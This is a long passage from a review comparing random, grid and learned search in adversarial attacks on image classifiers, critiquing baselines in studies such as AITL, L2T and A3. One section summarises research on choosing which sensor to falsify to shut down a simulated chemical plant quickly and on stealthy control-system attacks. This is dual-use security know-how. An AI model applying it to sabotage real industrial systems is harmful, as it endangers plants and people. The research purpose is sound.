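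All these figures allow a different setting for each image. The ART library's rotation and translation attack also uses a grid search, but according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), it picks one angle and one shift for the whole batch, which can be much weaker than choosing per image. On CIFAR-10, such a setting could leave accuracy anywhere from the grid's 3% to roughly the 61% of an average random setting. Someone who ran the library's version could conclude that a model resists rotations even though it misclassifies most images at one angle or another.

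### How close the grid comes to the optimum

A grid search only estimates the optimum, because a more harmful angle may lie between two grid points. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) measured this error by comparing the usual 775 settings with a finer grid of 7,500, made up of 75 angles and ten shifts along each axis. Across nine models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN (photographed house numbers), the finer grid lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. These differences are small compared with the gaps between the search methods.

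All nine models were trained on rotations and shifts chosen to make them misclassify images, so the finer grid might find more errors on an ordinary model. But on CIFAR-10, the coarse grid had already reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 2.8% in the earlier study, leaving little room for a finer grid to lower it further.

Yang and colleagues also confirmed that grid search was the strongest attack and that the gradient attack was very weak. One of their CIFAR-10 models had 91.8% accuracy on unchanged images, 89.9% under the gradient attack and 69.7% under grid search. Testing this model only with the gradient attack would have overstated its robustness by about 20 percentage points.

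### Guided search without gradients

In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tested an evolution strategy, a search that uses the results of earlier trials but not gradients, on the same three parameters. It starts from the unchanged image and draws each new setting from a bell curve centred on the most harmful setting found so far. It widens the curve after a success and narrows it after a failure.

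On MNIST, the guided and random searches each had ten trials. Random search lowered an ordinary model's accuracy to 27.2%, while the evolution strategy lowered it only to 37.6%, so guided search did about 10 points worse. The grid lowered accuracy to 0%, so both searches missed more harmful settings. (Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST model, a different network, kept 26% accuracy under the same grid.) Barbany Mayor suggests that the evolution strategy's bell curve rarely reached the edges of the range, where the most harmful settings usually lie.

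Raising the number of guided trials from ten to 100 left accuracy at 37.9%. Even blind search would normally improve with ten times as many trials, so this evolution strategy must have got stuck or contained a fault, and it represents guided search poorly. On four models trained to resist the attack, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other at ten trials.

Barbany Mayor then also let the attack stretch and slant the image, raising the number of parameters from three to six. Ten random draws reduced an ordinary model's accuracy to 0.2%, and 100 draws reduced it to zero. A model trained against the worst of ten random draws kept 75.9% accuracy when tested with ten draws but only 39.6% with 100. A grid as fine as the earlier one would have needed far too many trials in six dimensions, so nobody knows how much lower the accuracy could go.

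### Noise patterns with four parameters

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, attacked image classifiers with procedural noise, patterns that computer graphics artists use to imitate natural textures. Perlin noise gives winding bands and Gabor noise gives stripes. Each type has four parameters, such as the width of the bands. The attacker adds the pattern to an image, changing pixel values by at most 16 brightness steps, and needs to see only the model's top label.

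They drew 1,000 random settings for each type instead of using a grid, and tried all of them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they also tried 10,000 patterns in which every pixel was random. This many draws covers the whole range well, but the best draw may not be the optimum. The table shows the share of images that the network Inception v3 misclassified. Without noise, it misclassified 22.3%.

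| Type of noise | Weakest pattern | Median pattern | Strongest pattern | Best pattern for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% | 46.8% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% | 89.2% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% | 93.6% |

For Perlin noise, picking the strongest of 1,000 patterns for the whole dataset gained 15 points over the median pattern. Choosing a pattern for each image gained another 20. Luck explains very little of the first gain, because the standard error of one score on 5,000 images is only about 0.6 points. The strongest pattern also worked on other models, fooling VGG-19 on 86.7% of images, ResNet-50 on 77.4%, and a network trained to resist adversarial examples on 45.9%.

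Finding one good Perlin pattern takes few random draws. A quarter of the Perlin patterns fooled Inception v3 on at least 63.7% of images, so ten draws have a 94% chance of including one that strong. With ten times as many draws, no single pattern of random pixel noise fooled it on more than 27.9% of images. Restricting the search to Perlin noise therefore mattered much more than drawing more patterns.

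Co and colleagues also chose the parameters with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. They report that this made the attack five times as query-efficient as random selection. It also consistently beat L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that relies on gradients or estimates of them. This is evidence that guided search reduces the number of queries needed for a successful attack. That saving matters a lot to an attacker who pays for each query or fears that many queries will attract attention. However, an attacker who can make 1,000 queries per image already succeeds on 93.6% of images with randomly chosen parameters.

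The strength of these patterns follows a trend that an optimiser can learn, which probably explains why guided search did better here than with rotations. On every model, the parameter that sets the stripe spacing in Gabor noise had a correlation of at least 0.52 with the share of images fooled, and the correlation was 0.90 on the model trained to resist attacks. A few trials therefore give the search some information about settings it has not yet tried.

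### Choosing which sensor to falsify

In an industrial control system, computers read sensors and adjust valves or heaters to keep a process stable. An attacker who can falsify one sensor's reading has to choose which sensor, and there are few enough to try them all in a simulation. Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, did this for the Tennessee Eastman Plant, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993.

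The researchers ran 748 simulations of up to 72 hours and recorded how soon each attack forced the plant to shut down. The plant ran under one of two control programs, one reading 16 sensors and the other ten. The false reading was either a constant, the lowest value previously recorded for that sensor, or the highest. They assumed that the attacker gets only one try, since operators would investigate after the first.

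The informed attacker has a diagram of which sensors feed which control functions, but no simulator, and uses the diagram to pick sensors that influence unusually well-connected parts of the system. This method selected one sensor under the 16-sensor program and three under the ten-sensor program, where the attacker chooses among the three at random. The random attacker chooses among all the sensors. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues call a target near-optimal if it is among the three that shut the plant down fastest.

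| Control program | False reading | Near-optimal choice: random | Near-optimal choice: informed | Mean hours to shutdown: random | Mean hours to shutdown: informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 sensors | Constant | 19% | 100% | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 16 sensors | Lowest | 19% | 100% | 24.2 | 1.2 |
| 16 sensors | Highest | 19% | 100% | 24.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 sensors | Constant | 30% | 67% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 sensors | Lowest | 30% | 33% | 20.8 | 4.4 |
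| 10 sensors | Highest | 30% | 67% | 26.0 | 2.0 |

The constant-reading times come from runs without disturbances to the plant, and the other times are averages over 13 or 14 operating conditions. The random attacker's times leave out sensors that never caused a shutdown. With ten sensors, three were left out, so the random attacker also had a 30% chance of causing no shutdown, a risk the informed attacker avoided.

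The random attacker's 30% does not depend on how the plant behaves, because three of the ten sensors are near-optimal by definition. The ranking can also hide a large difference between attackers. When the false reading was the lowest recorded value, the informed attacker chose a near-optimal sensor 33% of the time, hardly more often than the random attacker's 30%. Yet the informed attacker's targets shut the plant down in 4.4 hours on average, compared with 20.8 hours for the random attacker's.

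The random attacker's odds are exact because the simulations covered every sensor. There is much less evidence for the informed method, which made only two selections, one for each control program. Three sensors picked at random from ten would include at least two of the three fastest about 18% of the time, and one picked at random from 16 would be among the three fastest 19% of the time. Both would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The same selections appear in all six rows of the table, so the rows are not six independent successes.

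The method may also be partly fitted to the plants on which the researchers tested it. It looks for patterns that resemble known software weaknesses, and Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues say they concentrated on two patterns that had proved useful in their experiments. A fair test would apply those two patterns to a plant that the researchers had not used to choose them.

A tuned fixed baseline would have done better than the informed attacker under the ten-sensor program. One sensor was among the three fastest for all three kinds of false reading, so an attacker who always chose it would have been close to optimal every time. But finding that sensor required the simulations, which the informed attacker was assumed to lack.

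### An optimal attack found by calculation

Some systems are simple enough that mathematics gives the best attack without any trials. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, considered a system that responds in proportion to whatever pushes it. An operator sees only noisy measurements and tries to keep the system near a target. The attacker can push the system itself by an amount $\rho_t$ at time $t$, and can shift the measurements by $\tau_t$. In their one-dimensional example, an attacker who must fix the whole plan in advance minimises

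$$S - \lambda D + \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{0.5} \rho_t^2\,dt.$$

$D$ is the operator's expected cost, which rises as the system moves away from its target, and $S$ is the average strength of the evidence a detector could collect against the attack. The last term penalizes hard pushes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of damage relative to detection. Zhou and Hu showed that the best $\rho$ and $\tau$ follow from a set of differential equations, which a computer can solve directly. They also derived an attack that adjusts its push as measurements arrive, although its shift of the measurements must still follow a fixed plan.

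They compared both attacks, at $\lambda = 0.3$, with a random control and a fixed baseline. The random control used Gaussian noise for both the push and the measurement shift. The fixed baseline was a sinusoid, $\rho_t = -\tau_t = \sin(8\pi t)$. In their simulations, the optimal attacks raised the operator's cost more and were harder to detect. They plotted the comparison but did not give numbers for the size of the advantage.

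Zhou and Hu do not report matching the attacks for magnitude. The noise and the sinusoid had a fixed size, while the size of the optimal attacks depended on $\lambda$. This matters less than it would for an image attack, because the optimal attacks did more damage and were also harder to detect. Shrinking the sinusoid until it was equally hard to detect could not make it as damaging. The optimal attacks may still have been larger, and the comparison does not account for that.

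Both comparators were also weak for reasons unrelated to size. The noise keeps changing direction and the sinusoid completes two full cycles during the run, which cancels much of their effect on the system. Both shift the measurements as strongly as they push the system, although Zhou and Hu proved that shifting the measurements alone always leaves evidence and that a push alone may leave none. A steady push with the same total effort as the optimal attack would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

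## Attacks that learn which image transformations to use

A computer can search almost the whole range of an attack with three parameters, but not of one that chains several image transformations, such as rotating, cropping and darkening. With 20 transformations to choose from and four in a chain, there are 160,000 ordered chains, even without counting different rotation angles or crop sizes. Researchers have therefore used trained networks and other learning methods to choose the transformations. The studies of two of these attacks, AITL (2021) and L2T (2024), include a random control. Random choice did nearly as well as learned choice on some of AITL's tests, but in the L2T study it was hardly better than leaving the image unchanged before computing the attack.

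### Why altered copies of an image help

A transfer attack often fails because the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share. To reduce this, the attacker makes $m$ altered copies of the current image at each step, computes the surrogate's gradient through each copy, and averages the results:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(T_i(x_t)), y\big).$$

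Here $T_i$ is the transformation that produces copy $i$. The average replaces the single gradient in MI-FGSM, and the rest of the attack stays the same. The attack uses the copies only to find a direction. It does not rotate or crop the finished adversarial image, so the perturbation budget is unaffected.

Rotating an image before passing it to the surrogate amounts to attacking a slightly different classifier. Averaging over several of these classifiers tends to cancel out pixel changes that help against only one of them and reinforces changes that help against most. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) describes the resulting perturbation as less dependent on a single input pattern or surrogate model. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) gives a related explanation, that the transformed copies smooth the surrogate's gradients.

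Image transformations can improve an attack without an optimiser to choose them. When Wang and colleagues added random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM, its average success rate over 13 models rose from 38.3% to 49.6%.

How much an optimiser can gain depends on how the attack combines its transformations. In a parallel combination, each transformation is applied to its own copy of the original image, so a bad one spoils only its share of the average. In a serial combination, each transformation acts on the output of the one before, so a bad one spoils the whole chain. Yun and colleagues tested 46 transformations and found that adding more in parallel mostly helped transfer and rarely hurt it, while serial chains could distort the image so much that transfer got worse. If adding parallel transformations rarely hurts, an attacker can use them all, which leaves little to learn. The choice of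 transformations matters more for AITL and L2T, which build serial chains and then average over several of them.

### How AITL makes its choice

*Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and Shan, 2021) introduced the Adaptive Image Transformation Learner (AITL), based on the idea that the best combination of transformations differs from image to image. Eight of its 20 transformations are geometric, such as rotation and cropping. Nine change colour or brightness, including one called Scale that divides every pixel value by the same number. The other three blend in another photograph or cut out a patch.

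To train the system, they repeated four steps over 1,000 images:

1. Draw a chain of four transformations at random.
2. Run MI-FGSM with that chain on a surrogate, the network MobileNet.
3. Record how many of ten other models the result fools.
4. Train a network to predict that share from the image and the chain.

The network learns to encode each chain as a list of numbers and to decode the list back into a chain. To attack a new image, AITL encodes a random chain, moves its list one step in the direction that raises the predicted success rate, and decodes the result into a new chain. It does this five times before the attack begins, and every step of the attack averages the gradients over the five new chains.

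AITL's output is therefore a random chain of transformations improved by one step. The network also picks only the kinds of transformation, not their strength. If it picks rotation, the angle is still random, within 30 degrees either way.

Yuan and colleagues tested AITL on another 1,000 images and on 18 models, none of which they had used in training. The scores are therefore not biased by choosing settings on the test data. But AITL had an advantage in information, because its training used measurements of real transfer to ten extra models. Training also took about 10,000 attacks, since it made ten passes over the training images with one chain per image in each pass.

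### Fixed, random and learned chains compared

The fixed baseline used the same four transformations for every image: blending in a faint second photograph, resizing, cropping and scaling. The random control was Yuan and colleagues' attack with transformations chosen at random instead of by the network. Every method averaged five copies per step. The table gives average success rates on models other than the surrogates. The "ordinary" models have no defence. The defended models were either trained on adversarial examples or have some other protection, such as compressing the image before classifying it.

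| Surrogate | Target models | Fixed | Random | Learned | Random minus fixed | Learned minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 6 ordinary | 81.5% | 86.0% | 92.8% | +4.5 | +6.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 11 defended | 45.1% | 44.8% | 61.0% | −0.3 | +16.2 |
| Inception-v4 | 6 ordinary | 83.7% | 85.6% | 92.5% | +1.9 | +6.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 11 defended | 55.2% | 50.2% | 68.8% | −5.0 | +18.6 |
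| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6 ordinary | 87.7% | 88.3% | 92.3% | +0.6 | +4.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 11 defended | 62.7% | 59.9% | 72.9% | −2.8 | +13.0 |
| ResNet-v2-101 | 6 ordinary | 78.0% | 84.2% | 86.3% | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| ResNet-v2-101 | 11 defended | 53.9% | 60.1% | 64.7% | +6.2 | +4.6 |
| All four together | 3 ordinary | 91.4% (doubtful) | 94.6% | 97.4% | +3.2 | +2.8 |
| All four together | 11 defended | 78.7% | 75.2% | 84.6% | −3.5 | +9.4 |

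The share of AITL's lead over the fixed chain that comes from variation depends on the surrogate and the targets. With Inception-v3 and ordinary targets, AITL led by 11.3 points, of which 4.5 came from variation. Against defended targets, random chains were no better than the fixed one, so variation explains none of the lead. With ResNet-v2-101 and ordinary targets, variation accounted for 6.2 of the 8.3 points. From this last test alone, one could reasonably conclude that learning added little.

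Averages can also hide differences between targets. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, random and fixed chains tied on the defended models, but random chains did 8.4 points better against a JPEG-compression defence and 3.9 points worse against one that removes noise with a trained network.

Which of the two controls was stronger depends on the doubtful figure in the table. For two of the three ordinary models, the fixed chain's success rates (88.1% and 90.0%) are identical to those of a simpler attack listed just above it, which suggests a copying error. In the text, Yuan and colleagues report that AITL beat the fixed chain by an average of 1.44 points, which would put the fixed chain at about 95.9%, above the random chains' 94.6%.

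Learned chains beat random ones in all 82 comparisons on individual unseen models. Some margins were under a point, and the comparisons share images and models, but a result this consistent is good evidence that the network learned something useful. Longer random chains would probably not have closed the gap. When Yuan and colleagues shortened AITL's chains to two transformations, it still beat random chains of four with Inception-v3, averaging 90.6% on the ordinary models and 53.7% on the defended ones.

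#### What the lead over random chains leaves open

Only a best-of-$N$ control could show how much of this lead comes from selection and how much from guided search. With the same 10,000 attacks that AITL uses for training, one could try 100 random chains on 100 training images each, then use the best five on every test image. If these five did as well as AITL, AITL's lead would show only that some chains are better than others in general.

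The claim that the best chain depends on the image also needs a separate test. AITL used Scale more often than any other transformation, so part of its advantage may come from a preference that works for nearly every image. A simple check would be to attack each image with the chains the network picked for a different image. If matching the chain to the image matters, the attack success rate should fall.

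A learned choice does not always beat a random one. AutoMA, another attack from 2021, picks transformations for each image using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to the rewards they earn. Unlike AITL, it applies only one transformation to each copy, from a pool of ten. Yuan and colleagues compare AutoMA's published results with their own random chains of four transformations, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. On three ordinary models, AutoMA averaged 88.2% and the random chains 88.6%. On three models trained to resist attacks, AutoMA was ahead by 42.4% to 40.3%. The random chains did about as well as the trained policy, but they also applied more transformations to each copy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

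### How AITL's findings shaped its random control

AITL chose from all 20 transformations, but the random control drew from only 12. According to the appendix, Yuan and colleagues counted how often the trained AITL used each transformation and concluded that geometric ones worked better than colour ones. They then removed every colour transformation except Scale from the random pool.

Removing eight of the 20 transformations changed the control a lot, because nearly nine in ten random chains of four drawn from the full set would have contained at least one of those eight. The random results in the table therefore come from a partly tuned control that benefited from what AITL had learned. If the removed transformations were as weak as the counts suggest, an untuned random control would have scored lower, making the gain from variation smaller and the gap between learned and random chains larger.

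They may not have been weak. Yun and colleagues found that simple colour changes, such as converting the image to greyscale, transferred well when combined with standard transformations, especially to models trained on adversarial examples. The two results can both be true, because AITL's colour transformation could go only halfway to greyscale and was applied in a serial chain, whereas Yun and colleagues mainly combined transformations in parallel.

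A better-matched control would be easy to run because AITL starts each search from a random chain drawn from the full pool. One could skip the improvement step and attack with these starting chains. The two attacks would then use the same pool, chain length and number of copies, and differ only in the improvement step. The control would also keep the same chains throughout an attack, as AITL does with its five. Yuan and colleagues do not state whether their random control did this. If it drew new chains at every step, it had more variety than AITL.

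### How L2T makes its choice

L2T (Learning to Transform) changes its transformations during the attack. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that the best transformation may change as the image changes. As motivation, they attacked a few images with five transformations and counted how many of nine other models each resulting image fooled. Shuffling blocks of the image worked best when the attack had one step, but cropping followed by scaling was the best pair when it had two. The experiment is weak evidence that the best sequence truly varies, because three steps allow 125 possible sequences, and the best of 125 will differ between images partly by luck.

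L2T has ten categories of transformation with ten settings each, or 100 settings in all. It assigns each setting a probability, starting from random values, and then repeats the following for ten steps:

1. Draw ten chains of two settings each according to the probabilities.
2. Average the surrogate's gradients over the ten altered copies and update the image as in MI-FGSM.
3. Measure the surrogate's loss on altered copies of the new image.
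4. Raise the probabilities of the settings that were in the chains, by more where the loss was higher.

In symbols, the amount by which L2T adjusts the probability $p_o$ of setting $o$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{l=1}^{10} L\big(f(\varphi^l(x)), y\big)\,\frac{\partial P(\varphi^l)}{\partial p_o},$$

where $\varphi^l$ is the $l$-th chain and $P(\varphi^l)$ is the product of the probabilities of its two settings. L2T needs no training beforehand and no extra models.

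L2T also learns from a poorer signal than AITL, because it uses only the surrogate's loss, whereas AITL learned from attacks on other models. The surrogate's loss is high when the perturbation survives a transformation, but also when the transformation has distorted the image so much that no classifier could recognise it. Rewarding high loss can therefore favour the destructive chains that Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

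### L2T's random control

For the control, Zhu and colleagues replaced the learned probabilities with a random choice of transformation at each step. The table gives average success over ten models, including the surrogate. The column without transformations gives results for plain MI-FGSM from the paper's appendix.

| Surrogate | No transformation | Random | Learned | Learned minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
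| ResNet-18 | 54.3% | 52.4% | 90.0% | 37.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4% | 59.1% | 91.9% | 32.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 91.0% | 37.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.8% | 56.6% | 92.8% | 36.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 40.5% | 43.0% | 78.8% | 35.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 82.4% | 38.0 |
| ViT | 53.6% | 58.4% | 90.1% | 31.7 |
| PiT | 52.1% | 54.5% | 93.5% | 39.0 |
| Visformer | 57.8% | 65.1% | 96.2% | 31.1 |

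The paper lists ten model names for these results but only nine pairs of values, so it is easy to match the values to the wrong surrogates. The L2T averages in the appendix agree with the nine values in the order shown here, which leaves Swin, the tenth model, without a result. This order is also consistent with the paper's statement that Visformer is the surrogate with the smallest gap, 31.12 points.

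Zhu and colleagues concluded that random sampling cannot find good transformations, but their random control did so badly that the result itself needs explaining. On average it beat plain MI-FGSM by only 2.4 points, and with two surrogates it did worse than MI-FGSM. In the AITL study, random chains on Inception-v3 raised success on ordinary models from 43.4% to 86.0%. Different models or images probably do not explain the gap between the studies, because plain MI-FGSM performed similarly in both. For example, when it used Inception-v3 to attack Inception-v4, it succeeded on 52.2% of images in one study and 49.3% in the other.

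### Why random choice looks strong in one study and weak in the other

L2T's pool contains much harsher transformations. AITL rotates images by at most 30 degrees, while L2T rotates them by 36 to 360 degrees. AITL's Scale operation divides pixel values by at most 16, and L2T's by up to 1,024. Six of L2T's ten scaling settings leave no pixel brighter than 8 out of 255, so the copy is almost black. Drawing at random from L2T's pool therefore wastes many copies, whereas Yuan and colleagues had already removed the transformations they thought weak from AITL's pool.

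The contents of the pool mattered even with learned probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues removed one category at a time, L2T's average success fell by between 3 and 14 points, depending on the category. (The text gives 23.5 points for scaling, but the values in the figure imply 13.5.)

The number of copies per step is another possible cause. L2T averages over ten copies, but Zhu and colleagues do not state how many the random version used. If it used only one, the comparison would not separate the effect of learning from the effect of averaging. In the AITL study, increasing the number of copies from five to 15 raised AITL's success against the defended models from 61.0% to 71.3%.

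However, L2T's own tests show that the number of copies cannot explain the whole gap. With ResNet-18 as surrogate and one copy per step, L2T still averaged 75.7%, 23 points above the random control. Chain length does not explain the whole gap either. With ten copies but only one transformation per chain, L2T averaged 82.6%. Subtracting both losses from its usual 90.0% leaves about 68%, still 16 points above the random control. This estimate is rough because the two losses may not simply add up.

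The algorithm as printed gives L2T little opportunity to learn to avoid bad transformations, which would be the obvious explanation for the remaining gap. In ten steps it draws 200 settings from a pool of 100, so it tries each about twice. Suppose every setting starts with a probability of 1% and the surrogate's loss is 10, which is already high. The derivative in the formula is then 0.01, the probability of the other setting in the chain. With the stated learning rate of 0.01, one appearance in a chain raises a setting's probability by 0.01 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.001, from 1% to 1.1%. Two appearances raise it to about 1.2%, and the other settings rise by similar amounts.

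With one copy per step, L2T draws only 20 settings in the whole attack, the first before it has learned anything. It still reaches 75.7%, so most of its strength must come from random transformations. By the same reasoning, the full version of L2T should perform much like random sampling from the same pool, yet the reported gap is 31 to 39 points. Either the software learns much faster than the published algorithm, or the random control differed from L2T in some way the paper does not describe. Until someone reruns the control with the same pool, chain length and number of copies as L2T, the gap is poor evidence that guided search helps.

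Other attacks in the same study also contradict the claim that random choice works badly. SIA cuts the image into blocks and applies a randomly chosen transformation to each. BSR shuffles the blocks and rotates them by random angles. Zhu and colleagues' results, averaged over the nine surrogates in the table, are as follows.

| Attack | How it picks transformations | Copies per step | Average success |
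|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 1 | 51.7% |
| L2T's random control | At random | Not stated | 54.1% |
| AutoMA | Learned | 5 | 74.6% |
| AITL | Learned | Not stated | 79.7% |
| SIA | At random, for each block | 20 | 80.5% |
| BSR | One type, with random details | 20 | 82.5% |
| L2T | Learned during the attack | 10 | 89.6% |

SIA and BSR beat two of the three learned attacks and trailed L2T by 7 to 9 points. L2T used half as many copies as they did, so it is the stronger attack as a whole. Its lead could still come from its wider pool of transformations rather than from learning which ones to use, since neither SIA nor BSR draws from that pool.

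### Later attacks that choose at random

Wang and colleagues reran both learned attacks in 2026 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but did not rerun either paper's random control. L2T averaged 76.4% over 13 models and AITL averaged 68.1%. SIA (71.1%) and BSR (74.0%) again fell between the two.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo et al., 2025) presents OPS, which was the strongest transformation attack in their comparison even though it does not learn which transformations to use. Guo and colleagues reasoned that the unknown target model probably resembles the surrogate, so an attack should work on many slight variations of the surrogate. OPS produces these variations by transforming the input or by adding a perturbation to it, then averages over random samples of both. It reached a success rate of 91.2%, nearly 15 points higher than L2T. The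 lead was largest on the hardest targets. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean the input, OPS succeeded on 88.9% of images and L2T on 42.1%.

OPS outperforms the learned attacks without learning which transformations to use. This does not show that learning is useless, because OPS also adds random perturbations and may compute more gradients per step. Wang and colleagues do not report using the same number of copies for every attack. Learning to choose among OPS's own transformations might work even better for the same amount of computation.

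Learning can also make an attack worse. ATTA (2021) trains a small network to imitate the distortions that best remove a perturbation, so that the attack can produce perturbations that withstand them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ATTA averaged 36.9% over the nine surrogates, 15 points below plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues found it only two points above MI-FGSM.

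## Automated search over attack settings compared with defaults and random search

Researchers built AITL and L2T specifically to choose image transformations. General-purpose search methods from machine learning can set an attack's other parameters, such as its step size, loss and number of steps. Two studies compared such methods with the best of 100 random trials. In one, guided search lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.3 points on average. In the other, the improvement was between 0.7 and 2.9 points, but guided search also used much more computation.

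### How guided searches choose the next trial

Bayesian optimisation, which Co and colleagues used to choose noise patterns, relies on a statistical model of the results so far. The model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts how well each untried setting would do and gives a measure of its uncertainty. An acquisition function combines the two into one number, and the search next tries the setting where that number is highest. A common choice is the expected improvement. If $b$ is the lowest robust accuracy found so far and $r(\theta)$ is the unknown robust accuracy under setting $\theta$, then

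$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; b - r(\theta))\big].$$

Suppose lower percentages are better and the best result so far is 50%. The model predicts 49% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 51% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is 1.0 points for A and 1.1 for B. The search tries B next because B has a fair chance of being much better than A, although it will probably be worse.

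*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) used a version of expected improvement that allows for noisy measurements. The search began with eight settings spread over the range, then chose 24 more one at a time.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits past trials into a good group, such as the best quarter, and the rest. It estimates how often each setting occurs in the good group, $l(\theta)$, and in the rest, $g(\theta)$, and favours settings where $l(\theta)/g(\theta)$ is high. Suppose four of the five best trials used a step size above 0.1, but only three of the other 15 did. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 above 0.1 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 below it, so the next trial will probably use a step size above 0.1.

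"Tree-structured" means that some settings exist only if a particular option is chosen first. For example, the C&W attack has a setting for the number of binary-search steps that other attacks lack. TPE can handle such dependencies, so it can choose an attack and its settings in one search. TPE was one of the two guided methods that beat random search on deep belief networks in the 2011 paper by Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues.

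An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used one called NSGA-II to choose chains of attacks. The search started with 20 random chains. In each of 40 rounds, it produced ten new chains by swapping parts between good ones and making small random changes, then kept the best of the old and new. In total, it generated about 420 chains. Evolutionary search doesn't require fitting a statistical model, but it usually needs many trials.

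### Defaults, random search and TPE on the same nine models

Yao and colleagues compared tuned settings with library defaults and, in a separate experiment, compared TPE with random search. Both experiments used the same nine CIFAR-10 classifiers with various defences. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A3, searches separately for each classifier. It uses TPE to choose 64 candidates and scores them on 100 images, then scores the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400, and keeps the winner. Using more images in later rounds makes the choice less dependent on luck. In its full form, A3 repeats the search twice on the images that remain unbroken, producing a sequence of three attacks. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

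To compare A3 with default settings, Yao and colleagues used four attacks: PGD, C&W, FGSM (which takes a single gradient step) and DeepFool (which looks for a small perturbation that crosses the nearest class boundary). They ran each attack with its library's default settings and kept the strongest result for each model. A3 then searched over the settings of the same four attacks, with each loss fixed at the library's version.

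| Model | Strongest attack with default settings | Robust accuracy, default | Robust accuracy, tuned | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C&W | 47.1% | 47.0% | 0.1 |
| 2 | PGD | 13.4% | 6.7% | 6.8 |
| 3 | DeepFool | 35.9% | 30.3% | 5.6 |
| 4 | DeepFool | 6.6% | 6.6% | 0.0 |
| 5 | PGD | 14.5% | 8.4% | 6.1 |
| 6 | PGD | 35.0% | 17.3% | 17.7 |
| 7 | C&W | 6.9% | 6.6% | 0.3 |
| 8 | PGD | 25.4% | 14.7% | 10.7 |
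| 9 | FGSM | 64.7% | 62.4% | 2.3 |

Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average. The largest drop in the table is 17.7 points, for Model 6. The paper's text gives this drop as 17.3 points, apparently repeating the model's remaining accuracy, 17.3%, by mistake.

The gains were uneven, and without Model 6 the average would be 4.0 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing poor default settings for PGD. On the four models where PGD was already the strongest default attack, tuning gained 10.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 on the other five. After tuning, PGD was the strongest attack on seven of the nine models.

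The tuned attacks typically used a relative step size of 0.1 instead of the default 1/40, and more than 60 steps instead of 40. With 40 steps of 1/40 each, a pixel can move by the full perturbation budget only if every step goes in the same direction, so the default is conservative. Since larger steps helped on most models, a single better default might have achieved much of the gain, but Yao and colleagues did not test one.

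Some of the gain may also come from extra computation. The tuned attacks took at least 1.5 times as many steps as the default, and the search could choose to repeat PGD up to ten times from random starting points. Brendel and colleagues had found that removing repetitions weakened attacks more than restricting them to one setting.

In the other experiment, Yao and colleagues gave TPE and random search 100 trials each on 100 images, and repeated the comparison five times for each model. TPE's best score was 1.3 points better on average, and the largest gap was 8.0 points, on Model 6. They concluded that random search was competitive, and noted that it is simpler and easier to run in parallel. If 8.0 is Model 6's average over the five repeats, TPE's lead on the other eight models averaged only about half a point, which is less than the one point that a single image is worth.

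#### What the two averages say together

Tuning gains 5.5 points over the defaults, and TPE gains 1.3 over random search. If these figures can be subtracted, which is not certain, random search alone would have gained 4.2 points, or about three quarters of the total. On Model 6, the same subtraction would attribute 8.0 of the 17.7 points gained, almost half, to guidance.

These fractions are at best a rough guide because the two experiments differ so much. The comparison with defaults covered four attacks with fixed losses, while the one with random search apparently covered all eight attacks in A3 and a choice of losses. The 5.5 points refer to robust accuracy under the finished attack, whereas the 1.3 points refer to the best score on the images used for the search, which includes a small term to break ties between attacks that succeed on equally many images.

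Selection bias also inflates both scores behind the 1.3-point difference. It may inflate random search's score more, because TPE's later trials resemble one another and so tend to succeed on the same images. If so, TPE's true lead is somewhat larger. A study could settle this by running the defaults, 64 random trials and 64 TPE trials over the same range, then scoring the three results on new images.

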